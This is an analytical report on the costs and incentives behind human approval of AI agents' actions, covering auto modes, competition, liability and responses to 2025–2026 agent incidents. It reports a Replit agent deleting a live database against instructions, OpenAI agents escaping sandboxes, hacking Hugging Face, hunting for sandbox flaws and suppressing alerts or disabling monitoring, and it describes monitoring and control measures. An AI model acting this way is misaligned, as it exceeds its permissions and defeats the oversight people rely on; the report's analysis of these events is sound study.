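Careful approval of irreversible actions can save a company money, but the people who decide whether to keep the approval step would often bear only part of the loss it prevents. A programmer loses time to approval prompts every day, while an accident may never happen, or may harm someone else. Employers and companies that sell agents have their own reasons to want fewer prompts, and competition can strengthen those reasons.

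### Users hand over more as they gain experience

In February 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default, Anthropic published a study of how users' supervision changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns (the work between the agent starting and stopping) compared with 5% for new users.

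Anthropic infers that users change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users who approve each action rarely need to interrupt, because they can refuse at the prompt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That approach suits software, where people can test the result before releasing it. The agent also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. But according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so these stops may have become less common since the study.

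The other reading is that supervision weakened. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users interrupt fewer than 10% of turns. If a turn has about 10 actions, as in Anthropic's usage data, they interrupt roughly once every 110 actions. Many interruptions have little to do with safety. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the five most common reasons, though some of the corrections may have stopped one.

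Mitchell and colleagues add that people who stop doing a task gradually lose the skill to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because the operator is least prepared to intervene when the automation fails. Developers may also train agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the training could reward agents for sounding confident.

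Anthropic's data doesn't establish how much experience itself changes users' behavior. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more interruptions. The study also covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have disliked prompts from the start, in which case experience had less effect than the figures suggest.

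Independent data give some support to both readings. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns but objected to its work afterwards in 45.7%. They were clearly paying attention, but mostly to results. Checking results lets users fix a bug, but it doesn't let them stop an agent from deleting a database.

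The share of sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. Code from these sessions had about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code that developers and agents wrote together. Yet developers kept 65% of the agent's lines, compared with 56% in the shared sessions. Baumann and colleagues note that developers may have kept more because the code was better or because they scrutinized it less. The higher vulnerability rate makes the second explanation more likely, although the two types of sessions may have involved different kinds of projects.

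By mid-2026, many users had removed most approval prompts themselves. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode, and 49.5% of active command-line users had a standing permission for shell commands. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. The share with a standing permission was growing by about one percentage point a week.

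Auto mode can increase oversight for users who had already granted broad permissions, because it sets aside the broadest of those permissions and sends the affected commands to the automated check. People who were still answering prompts get most of the time savings.

### How sellers changed the defaults

Anthropic took less than five months to turn auto mode from a preview into the default for most of its subscribers.

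| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| March 24 | Team customers can try auto mode as a research preview, and Anthropic advises using it in isolated environments |
| July 10 | Auto mode becomes generally available to all Claude Code users |
| August 7 | Anthropic stops charging subscribers for the computing that the check uses |
| August 14 | New Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode |
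| October 22 | Anthropic announces that most Claude apps will do the same on these plans from the following week |

The first two dates come from Anthropic's launch announcement. Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported the August 14 change as it took effect. Later versions of Claude Code extended the default to business plans and cloud providers.

Anthropic also made it easier to leave manual approval. Users who had chosen another default may be asked once whether to switch. In recent versions, a prompt for a shell command usually includes an option to approve the command and turn on auto mode. But when another program starts Claude Code with no permission mode set, the session now begins in Manual mode and refuses any action that needs an approval it doesn't have.

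OpenAI took a similar step in April 2026, about a month after Anthropic's preview, when Trębacz and colleagues announced Auto-review, the automated check in Codex. Users needed three matching settings to turn it on until August, when OpenAI replaced them with a single command-line option, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026). Auto-review remained optional, and at the end of August Codex still prompted users by default when the agent tried to leave the sandbox, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026). Cursor instead used a sandbox to reduce the number of stops for approval.

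Other products never relied much on approval. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found that Perplexity's Comet browser gave users no way to take part once a task had started, whereas the ordinary chat versions of Google Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude carried out one set of actions and then waited for the user.

The short gap between Anthropic's preview and OpenAI's release is consistent with competition, but both companies were trying to solve the same problem for their users and might have made these changes anyway.

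### Why longer runs pay the seller

Customers who pay by the token pay more when an agent works longer. In the earlier example, an agent with approval prompts did 13% of the work it could have done by running all week. If the customer had enough tasks to fill the week, removing the prompts would multiply token use and the bill by about 7.5.

The Bun port, which ran unattended, used about $15,000 of tokens a day. If a person had approved 7.2% of the actions, the delay would have cut that to about $1,200 a day. A customer facing that delay might not have started the project.

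Sessions where the agent writes nearly all the code also cost more per line. Baumann and colleagues report a median of $2.71 per 100 committed lines for these sessions, compared with $0.92 when developers and agents share the writing. These figures don't measure how approval affects spending, because a developer can approve every action and still let the agent write all the code.

The incentive is weaker for subscriptions. A subscriber pays the same monthly fee however long the agent works, up to a usage limit, so extra work costs the seller money and brings in revenue only if it leads the customer to stay or upgrade. Anthropic still took on the cost of the automated check for subscribers, and it promotes auto mode as a way to leave models such as Claude Opus 5 running for hours.

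In its February study, Anthropic advised policymakers against requiring approval of every action, which it said would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". Such a rule would also reduce Anthropic's sales. The advice fits the evidence that people catch little when they have to approve everything, but most of that evidence also comes from Anthropic. The independent user studies had more mixed results, with people catching around half of the errors.

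### What employers report

Employers gain the extra output, about 25% more pull requests by Anthropic's count, and may save some of their reviewers' time. In *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work*, Gillespie (2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 518 American executives on how much human approval their companies require.

| Company's approach to AI-powered work | Share of executives |
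|---|---|
| People approve every action that is feasible to review | 26% |
| People approve most actions | 29% |
| People step in only for high-stakes actions | 30% |
| No human approval | 15% |

Zapier, which paid for the survey, sells automation software with a human-approval feature. It benefits if readers conclude that companies are automating quickly and need better checkpoints. The survey covered only companies with at least 100 employees and a written AI policy, and these companies probably require more approval than others. Its questions covered AI-powered work in general, so the answers may describe simple automations as well as agents. The results are best taken as a sign that companies differ widely.

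The published results don't include how many companies plan to drop approval. The closest figure is the share of executives who think their workplace has too much oversight of AI, though they may not plan to change it. That share was 49% among the 38% whose companies had suffered from unreviewed AI work, and 9% among those whose companies had not. Together, that is about a quarter of all the executives.

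It seems odd that the executives whose companies had been harmed were the ones who wanted less oversight. Gillespie suggests that heavy oversight may lead reviewers to approve work without checking it, or that companies that watch closely notice more problems. Some companies may also have added approvals after something went wrong and then found them tiresome. A single survey can't separate these explanations. Gillespie also claims that companies that require approval for everything get no better output than those that step in only for high-stakes work, but the published results don't measure output.

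Employers can now automate the approval of finished code as well. Anthropic's Claude Ship reviews pull requests, fixes problems and approves routine changes under rules that the team writes. According to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, Anthropic's Claude Code team more than doubled its merged pull requests between June and September, while the share it later reversed fell by more than 40%. An exact doubling and a fall of exactly 40% would mean that the team reversed 20% more changes in total. Anthropic recommends that most customers first run the tool without letting it decide anything.

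### Two competing firms

Competition can push a firm to drop approval even when it would prefer that all firms kept it. Suppose two firms sell similar software, and each makes $10 million a year in profit while a person approves its agents' irreversible actions. Dropping approval saves a firm $0.5 million in labour and delay but adds $1 million in expected accident losses. It also lets the firm release features sooner, which takes $2 million of profit from the other firm if that firm still requires approval.

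| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | A: $10m, B: $10m | A: $8m, B: $11.5m |
| **A drops approval** | A: $11.5m, B: $8m | A: $9.5m, B: $9.5m |

A earns $1.5 million more by dropping approval, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both drop approval and earn $9.5 million each, although they would earn $10 million each if both kept it.

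With these figures, the dilemma exists only if the added accident losses are between $0.5 million and $2.5 million. Above $2.5 million, the losses exceed the saving and the captured profit combined, so both firms keep approval. Below $0.5 million, both firms are better off without approval even if neither takes a customer from the other. Most routine prompts probably fall in this lower range, because they cost a lot and prevent little harm. The dilemma is more plausible for careful approval of irreversible actions, where approval can prevent a lot of harm.

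Customers may also care less about speed than the example assumes. Releases grew far less than commits in Demirer and colleagues' study, so faster coding may win few customers. Neither firm would gain by dropping approval if doing so took less than $0.5 million from the other firm.

The two firms might also keep approval because they expect to compete for many years. If B responds a year after A drops approval, A gains $1.5 million in the first year and then loses $0.5 million in every later year. Keeping approval is better for A if it values a dollar of next year's profit at 75 cents or more today. But B can respond only if it notices that A has dropped approval, and a firm's permission settings are hard to see from outside.

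### When others bear the harm

The example counts only the losses that the firms bear themselves. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that firms deploy unverified work because part of the harm falls on others. In their model, cheaper computing keeps lowering the cost of agents' work, while checking it still takes scarce human time. When a check costs more than the firm's own expected loss from a failure, the firm rationally skips it, and others bear the remaining risk.

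Catalini and colleagues measure the resulting flow of bad work as

(1 − τ) × (1 − verified share) × agent labour

where τ runs from 0 to 1 and describes how closely the agents follow what people actually want. Suppose agents do 1,000 hours of work, people can verify 600 of them, and τ is 0.95. The bad work then comes to 5% of 400 hours, or 20 hours. If the agents' work doubles and people can still verify only 600 hours, it comes to 5% of 1,400, or 70 hours. So doubling the agents' work more than triples the bad work.

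Some of that work looks fine for a long time. For example, code can pass every test and still contain a vulnerability that nobody discovers for years. The firm gains from the code immediately, but when an attacker finds the flaw, the loss may fall on the firm's customers.

Catalini and colleagues expect checking agents' work to become harder over time. If agents do the routine work, junior staff get less of the practice they need to become good reviewers. Firms will also use AI to check AI because it is cheaper, but the agent and the checker may miss the same errors.

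The argument is theoretical and includes no estimate of how much unverified work firms deploy. It also assumes that verified work is safe, but Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. A firm could therefore count more of its work as verified without preventing much harm. In that study, the automated check did far better than people, so shared blind spots weren't a serious problem. They could matter more for subtle errors than for obviously dangerous commands.

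In the earlier example, a careful $7 approval broke even at a loss of about $1,200 if the company bore the full loss. If the company bears only a tenth, the break-even loss rises to about $12,000. For a loss of $5,000, each approval prevents $30 of expected harm, only $3 of which would fall on the company. Dropping the check therefore saves the company $4 per approval and costs everyone else $27 in expected harm.

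### What keeps approval in place

Liability can move that loss back to the company. If each firm in the two-firm example also caused $2 million of expected harm to outsiders and had to pay for it, its accident losses would be $3 million and neither firm would drop approval. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules for this reason, and so does MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a summary from Catalini's university. But liability works only if the victim can trace the harm to the agent and the company can afford to pay. A start-up with $100,000 in the bank has little reason to care whether it causes a $1 million loss or a $10 million one, because it can't pay for either.

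A contract that makes the customer responsible for what its agent does gives the customer more reason to keep approval and the seller less reason to make it the default. Sellers' warnings, such as Anthropic's advice to keep reviewing sensitive operations, also shift responsibility toward the customer. A contract between seller and customer doesn't help an outsider whose data the agent leaks, unless the law gives that person a claim.

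Insurance can weaken or preserve a firm's reason to keep approval, depending on how the insurer sets the premium. If a policy covers 80% of a firm's accident losses for a flat premium, dropping approval in the two-firm example adds only $0.2 million to the firm's own losses. Each firm saves $0.5 million, so both would drop approval. If the insurer charges firms without approval an extra $0.8 million to cover the added payouts it expects, the firm again faces the whole $1 million. The insurer could also refuse to cover unapproved payments. In either case, it needs to know whether a person really reviews the requests.

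*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists evidence that could show whether people actually review an agent's requests, including how long they take to approve, how often they edit or reject a request, and whether the screen shows them the consequences. It also lists tests with planted requests, similar to the one in Anthropic's study. If people approve everything as a formality, the agent is more autonomous than the company claims in its policy.

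Regulation probably does more to preserve approval than any of these. In Zapier's survey, 66% of executives said their companies set approval policies around regulatory or compliance requirements, while 52% said they set them around whether an action can be undone. Most of the evidence that approval prompts are disappearing comes from programming, which accounts for nearly half of all agent actions on Anthropic's developer platform. Finance, sales and customer service each account for no more than a few percent. In finance and medicine, checking an agent's work can take as much expertise as doing it, so users there may be slower to give up approval.

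Reputation also gives sellers a reason to be careful. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, to compare its automated check with OpenAI's by hiding malicious instructions in material the agents would read. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of the difference seems to come from the models rather than the checks, since only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models without the check. Still, Anthropic evidently thinks customers will choose an agent partly on safety.

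Sellers also keep approval for some actions where mistakes would be costly. Claude Duet, an Anthropic agent that works in people's connected accounts while they are away, asks the user to approve every payment, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026). It won't trade securities or move money between bank accounts even if the user approves.

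## What was restricted after the agent incidents of 2025 and 2026

The responses to several accidents between July 2025 and September 2026 restricted AI agents in many ways, but few required a person to approve an agent's actions. This was despite the fact that a serious accident should strengthen the legal, regulatory and reputational reasons for human approval. In these accidents, an agent deleted a customer's live database, bad advice from an AI tool contributed to an outage at Amazon, and OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems.

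### Replit's separate databases

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs applications for people who may not be able to program. In July 2025, the agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying the product. He had told it to change nothing without his permission. This approval rule existed only as an instruction to the model, and no technical limit stopped the agent from breaking it.

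Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. The agent would build applications using the test database, so a mistaken deletion would not reach live records. Masad also promised easier restoration from backups and a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change code. The planning mode lets users reject work early, while the other two changes protect data even if nobody is watching the agent.

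Replit could instead have enforced Lemkin's rule by making the agent stop for approval before every deletion. At the rates in the earlier break-even example, a careful approval costs about $7, and a reviewer who catches 60% of harmful requests would still let through 40% of mistaken deletions. Separation has no cost per deletion, but it adds a cost later, when someone has to move finished changes into the live system.

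### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, after a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site, journalists reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement, and in its own statement it called reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools "false".

AI's role in the outages is also disputed. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about them. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but the reference was gone by the time of the meeting, according to another article in Fortune (2026). Amazon says that only one incident involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

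Amazon seems to have slowed some changes. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" across critical engineering systems, which included documenting changes before deployment. Dave Treadwell, who runs Amazon's e-commerce services, told staff the temporary practices would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the retail business.

Both accounts could be true, because a rule for every change to a critical system would slow AI-assisted changes without singling out engineers who use AI. The evidence best supports a temporary check on critical systems and doesn't establish that Amazon ever had a lasting approval rule for AI. If the reset ran for the announced 90 days, it ended in June.

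That month, Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer and vice-president at Amazon Security, argued against repeated approval altogether. He told The Register that people who approve agents' actions over and over do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (reported in Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). He prefers narrow permissions, automated checks and a separate identity for each agent, so that the logs show which agent acted and for whom. The employee who deployed the agent remains responsible for what it does.

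Brandwine also described agents that become fixated on a destructive step, such as deleting and recreating a database when the task was only to upgrade it. Explaining to the agent why this would cause an outage worked much better than only forbidding it. Cursor saw a similar result when it added explanations to its sandbox's error messages. Hembree points out that Amazon has a commercial interest in this argument, because customers can run far more agents on its cloud service if nobody has to approve each action.

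*Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that by November Amazon had revised its guidelines for software engineers to put results for customers ahead of how much AI they use. The change could discourage people from using agents just to meet a target, but it doesn't limit what an agent may do. Bishop also describes a team at Amazon's cloud business that took a new AI model from concept to public release in less than a week, so at least part of the company was still moving quickly.

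### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and four other unnamed services (Fortune, 2026). The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In training runs that began in May and June, agents had already found ways to reach the internet and communicate with one another, although OpenAI had not enabled either in many of the environments.

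OpenAI had previously paused a model that kept escaping its sandbox, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s maths-cracking AI kept escaping its sandbox, so it pulled the plug*. It had built the model to work alone for hours or days. In one test, the model was told to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark called for a pull request on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a flaw in its sandbox, found one and used it to post the code publicly. Earlier models had given up when they met such obstacles.

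More approval prompts would probably not have prevented either escape. A person can refuse an action only if the system flags it for approval and pauses the agent first. These agents used routes that their developers had failed to close, so no prompt would have appeared. A company that relies on approval also needs a working sandbox.

Monitoring might have helped, since OpenAI claims in a section heading of its technical report on the breach that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. But the company had not applied its monitoring to every training and evaluation run that used tools. It later admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Extending its existing monitoring was therefore an obvious response.

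### OpenAI's August pause

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools that might have internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then decided case by case whether the other jobs could resume.

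On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold at the time of the announcement, while smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

Some restrictions lasted longer because OpenAI had separately determined on August 7 that Astra, a model it was developing, might have critical cyber capabilities, the company's highest level of concern about hacking. When OpenAI announced the pause, many jobs involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems. It moved safety and alignment work first, so the restrictions delayed other research more.

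OpenAI replaced the pause with isolation and monitoring. Code written by a model now has to run in a stronger sandbox, and a break-in at one point in the network should not by itself give an agent access to the internet. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something suspicious. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the work.

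Under this system, people decide whether to stop an agent, but the agent doesn't need their permission to act. If both periods ran to their limit, an agent taking 280 actions an hour, as in the earlier examples, could take another 280 before anyone stopped it. Stopping it within an hour may be soon enough to end a slow search for a way out of the sandbox, but not to prevent a deletion.

### What the monitoring costs

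OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between jobs. This is one of the few published figures on the cost of any response to the incidents. OpenAI also reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the security work, but gives no amount.

If OpenAI has a fixed amount of computing, a 20% monitoring overhead reduces the monitored work to 1/1.2, or 83%, of what it would otherwise be. Over a year, that is the same loss as a pause of about two months. The two-week pause and the 11-day one that followed in September total 25 days, so a year of monitoring could reduce work more than both pauses combined. The comparison is rough because the pauses and the monitoring affected different jobs, and OpenAI may be able to buy more computing.

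Monitoring is still much cheaper than having people approve actions. Monitoring that added 20% to the computing bill for the Bun port would have cost about $33,000 and caused little delay. Having people approve 7.2% of the actions would have cost about $78,000 in wages and delayed the port by more than four months.

### The September pause

In September, OpenAI's monitors detected a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Reports disagree on when this happened. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, a syndicated article, dates the model's internet access to September 2. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's own account, dates the pause from September 20 to October 1. The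 Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* also implies that the pause began on September 20, quoting OpenAI as saying it resumed on October 1, "11 days" later.

Both events, the model reaching the internet and OpenAI pausing training, are much more likely to have happened on September 20. A dropped zero would explain NDTV's date of September 2. If the model had reached the internet on September 2 and OpenAI had paused training on September 20, the company would have waited 18 days to act on the kind of alert that its staff are supposed to resolve within the hour.

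*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report carried by KQED, gives a third date for the pause. It places the decision hours after OpenAI disclosed on Friday, September 25, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites during the summer. OpenAI's own dates put the start of the pause five days earlier, so September 25 is probably when the company announced it.

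OpenAI used the 11 days to have teams of agents attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It then resumed training with internet access barred.

The exercise also helped other companies. One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool used by Bun and many other programs, and could have let attackers run their own code on affected systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in February without knowing it was a security problem, but released a new version only after OpenAI told them. An estimate of the pause's net cost should count this benefit, even though most of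 it went to others.

OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. But METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety evaluators, announced on October 22 that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

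### What remained in force in November

On November 18, OpenAI published a description of its current safeguards. According to EconoTimes, the company still trains its research models without live internet access. It monitors most uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools, and has teams of models try to break out of its systems.

If a research model reaches the internet, the system now pauses the work automatically and alerts security staff. This reverses part of the August procedure, which gave people up to half an hour to decide whether an alert was false before they had to stop the agent. Another system, Control Room, can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. At 280 actions an hour, an agent would take about three more actions in that time.

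The limits change as a model moves towards release. Before employees can use it outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Employees can then use it with access to the internet and company systems. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage. This review is a form of approval, but it applies to the whole model, which may then take millions of actions without anyone approving them.

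OpenAI says stronger evidence requirements slow its releases, and that it has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It publishes no estimate of the revenue this delayed. A competitor without the same requirements could release first, so OpenAI has a reason to relax them later unless others adopt them too.

Anthropic responded similarly after its own models broke into other organisations' systems. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. These restrictions affected Anthropic's research and testing but did not require customers to approve more actions. That same summer, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most subscribers.

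### The federal accord and California's lawsuit

In September 2026, major AI companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls and outside auditors. KPBS notes that the agreement is nonbinding. A company that ignored it might be embarrassed but would face no penalty under the accord.

American lawmakers have also introduced bills, including the AI Kill Switch Act, the Stop Rogue AI Act, the Frontier Act and the AI Agent Accountability Act. A bill imposes no direct cost unless it becomes law, and the cost then depends on the kind of control it requires. A kill switch lets someone stop a running agent, so the agent loses no time unless someone uses the switch. Liability makes the company pay for harm but lets it choose how to prevent it. The costs calculated for approval prompts apply only to rules that make the agent wait for a person's decision.

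On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's existing public-nuisance and unfair-competition laws. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office claims that OpenAI knew the danger its models posed but still tested them with too little oversight in a "flawed and exploitable" environment. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

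These are allegations, and OpenAI objects that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The state wants a court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from practices the state considers risky. According to KPBS, the state also wants damages.

If the suit succeeds, it will shift some of the expected harm back to OpenAI. That would give the company more reason to pay for human approval, but also for any cheaper control that prevented the same harm.

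A judge could in theory order OpenAI to have people approve certain actions, but an order to improve safeguards and monitoring would be a more natural remedy, because the state's complaint is that these were missing. In the suit, Bonta also gives reasons to doubt monitoring. According to the Associated Press, he cites OpenAI's own October report that agents deployed inside the company were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

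### A human decision before someone is fired

California has gone further in employment. Starting in July 2027, its SB 947 requires independent human corroboration before an employer uses an automated system's output to fire or discipline a worker. This is a full approval mandate because the employer can't act until a person has checked the grounds for the decision.

The law is narrower than earlier proposals. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, a related bill that would have required employers to notify workers about many kinds of automated decision systems. He objected to its broad restrictions and to notice requirements that covered even innocuous tools. A requirement limited to firing and discipline affects far fewer decisions, but mistakes in those decisions do the most damage.

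The cost should also be modest. Suppose an employer disciplines or dismisses 50 people a year on the recommendation of an automated system, and corroborating each case takes a reviewer three hours at $100 an hour. That comes to $300 per case, or $15,000 a year. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of those, the review breaks even when a wrongful decision causes a loss of $300/(0.05 × 0.6), or $10,000. A worker can easily lose that much by being out of a job for a few months.

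The worker bears most of the loss from a mistaken dismissal, so an employer acting only in its own interest might skip the review. Pausing a dismissal for a day loses almost nothing, whereas a coding agent that pauses 20 times an hour loses much of its output. The number of decisions and the effect of delay explain why a legislature might accept an approval rule for firing but not for routine actions by coding agents.

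### The EU's oversight rule and its delay

Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires human oversight, but it rarely requires approval of each action. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. The people overseeing a system must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Oversight measures must fit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

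A company could meet much of this duty by having a trained person watch the system and intervene when necessary. Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration and border control. This approval mandate predates all the incidents in this section.

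The high-risk rules cover uses such as hiring, credit and education, along with AI in certain regulated products. Writing software is not in itself a high-risk use, so most coding agents fall outside Article 14 unless a company uses them as part of a high-risk system.

The EU has postponed these rules. They now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and in August 2028 instead of August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Based on the European Commission's 2021 estimate of what human oversight would cost users, the 16-month delay for listed uses saves about €6,700 to €10,700 per system, before subtracting any harm the oversight would have prevented.

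The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, months before the Hugging Face breach, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The delay therefore does not show that lawmakers ignored the agent incidents, but it does show that a government can postpone a binding oversight rule before it takes effect.

### Where approval survived

| Response | Who is bound | How long | Must a person approve? |
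|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's database separation | Replit's agent | No announced end | No |
| Amazon's code safety reset | Engineers changing critical systems | 90 days, as announced | Disputed |
| OpenAI's August pause | OpenAI's own research | Two weeks, longer for some jobs | Before some work resumed |
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI's own research | 11 days | Before work resumed |
| OpenAI's current safeguards | OpenAI's research, staff use and releases | In force on November 18 | The model, before each stage |
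| Anthropic's pauses | Anthropic's own research and testing | Several weeks for training environments | No approval rule for customers |
| White House accord | Companies that signed, voluntarily | No binding term | No |
| SB 947 | California employers | From July 2027 | Each firing or disciplinary decision |
| Article 14 | Providers and users of high-risk AI in the EU | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Mainly biometric matches |

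The incidents mostly led to isolation, monitoring and testing, followed by voluntary audits and a lawsuit. The clearest approval rules in the table, SB 947 and the biometric provision of Article 14, cover decisions about individual people and did not originate in the agent incidents. Amazon's reset comes closest to a counterexample because it deliberately slowed changes after a series of outages, but it was temporary, and the company denies that it created an approval requirement for AI.

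Part of the reason is the type of accident. Replit's agent ignored an instruction, and OpenAI's agents found gaps in the company's infrastructure. Better technical limits were the direct remedy in both cases. If a company's agent had instead made a large payment to the wrong account after a routine prompt, customers might have demanded a second human signature. The Hugging Face breach also happened during research, where agents can take thousands of actions without a user present, so the response to it is weak evidence of how governments would react if agents harmed many customers in ordinary use.

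The companies also chose most of these remedies themselves. They had good technical reasons to prefer isolation and monitoring, but they save money when agents don't have to wait for people. The stated costs are too incomplete to tell which reason mattered more. OpenAI was willing to stop some of its most valuable work for weeks and to use about a fifth more computing on monitored work, so it did not choose the cheapest response. But after each pause, it let its agents resume without requiring a person to approve each action.

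## Testing whether an approval mandate would last

The responses to the agent incidents are too recent to show how long a rule requiring a person's decision would last, but older industries have a longer record. After an air crash, a rail disaster, a nuclear accident and an oil-well blowout, regulators either added a person to the work or stopped the work.

### A second person in the cockpit

On March 24, 2015, a Germanwings pilot locked himself alone in the cockpit of an Airbus A320 and, prosecutors believe, deliberately flew it into a mountain in the French Alps. All 150 people on board died. According to Reuters' *Lufthansa to Toughen Up Cockpit Rules*, Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, said two days later that it saw no reason to change its procedures hastily. The next day it announced that it would require two crew members in the cockpit at all times.

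On the same day, the European aviation regulator, EASA, issued *Authorised persons in the flight crew compartment* (2015), which recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit throughout a flight or take equivalent measures. For example, a flight attendant could come in while one pilot went to the toilet. EASA called the recommendation temporary, and airlines were free to ignore it.

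The direct cost was small because airlines didn't have to hire anyone. EASA's bulletin gives no estimate, but if each of two pilots leaves the cockpit once for five minutes and a flight attendant earns $30 an hour, the rule uses $5 of the attendant's time per flight. The airline pays for that time, and the cabin has one fewer attendant for ten minutes.

Many of the people who had to follow the recommendation disliked it. EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016) covers almost 3,800 respondents, 86% of them individual pilots. The pilots' answers matched those of their unions, so EASA also analysed a smaller group in which pilots counted for less. Of its 268 respondents, 62% said the measure was not an effective and appropriate response to the risk, and 30% said it was. People who saw new dangers most often mentioned security, and some mentioned distraction and extra work for cabin crew. EASA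 warned that the respondents might not represent the industry.

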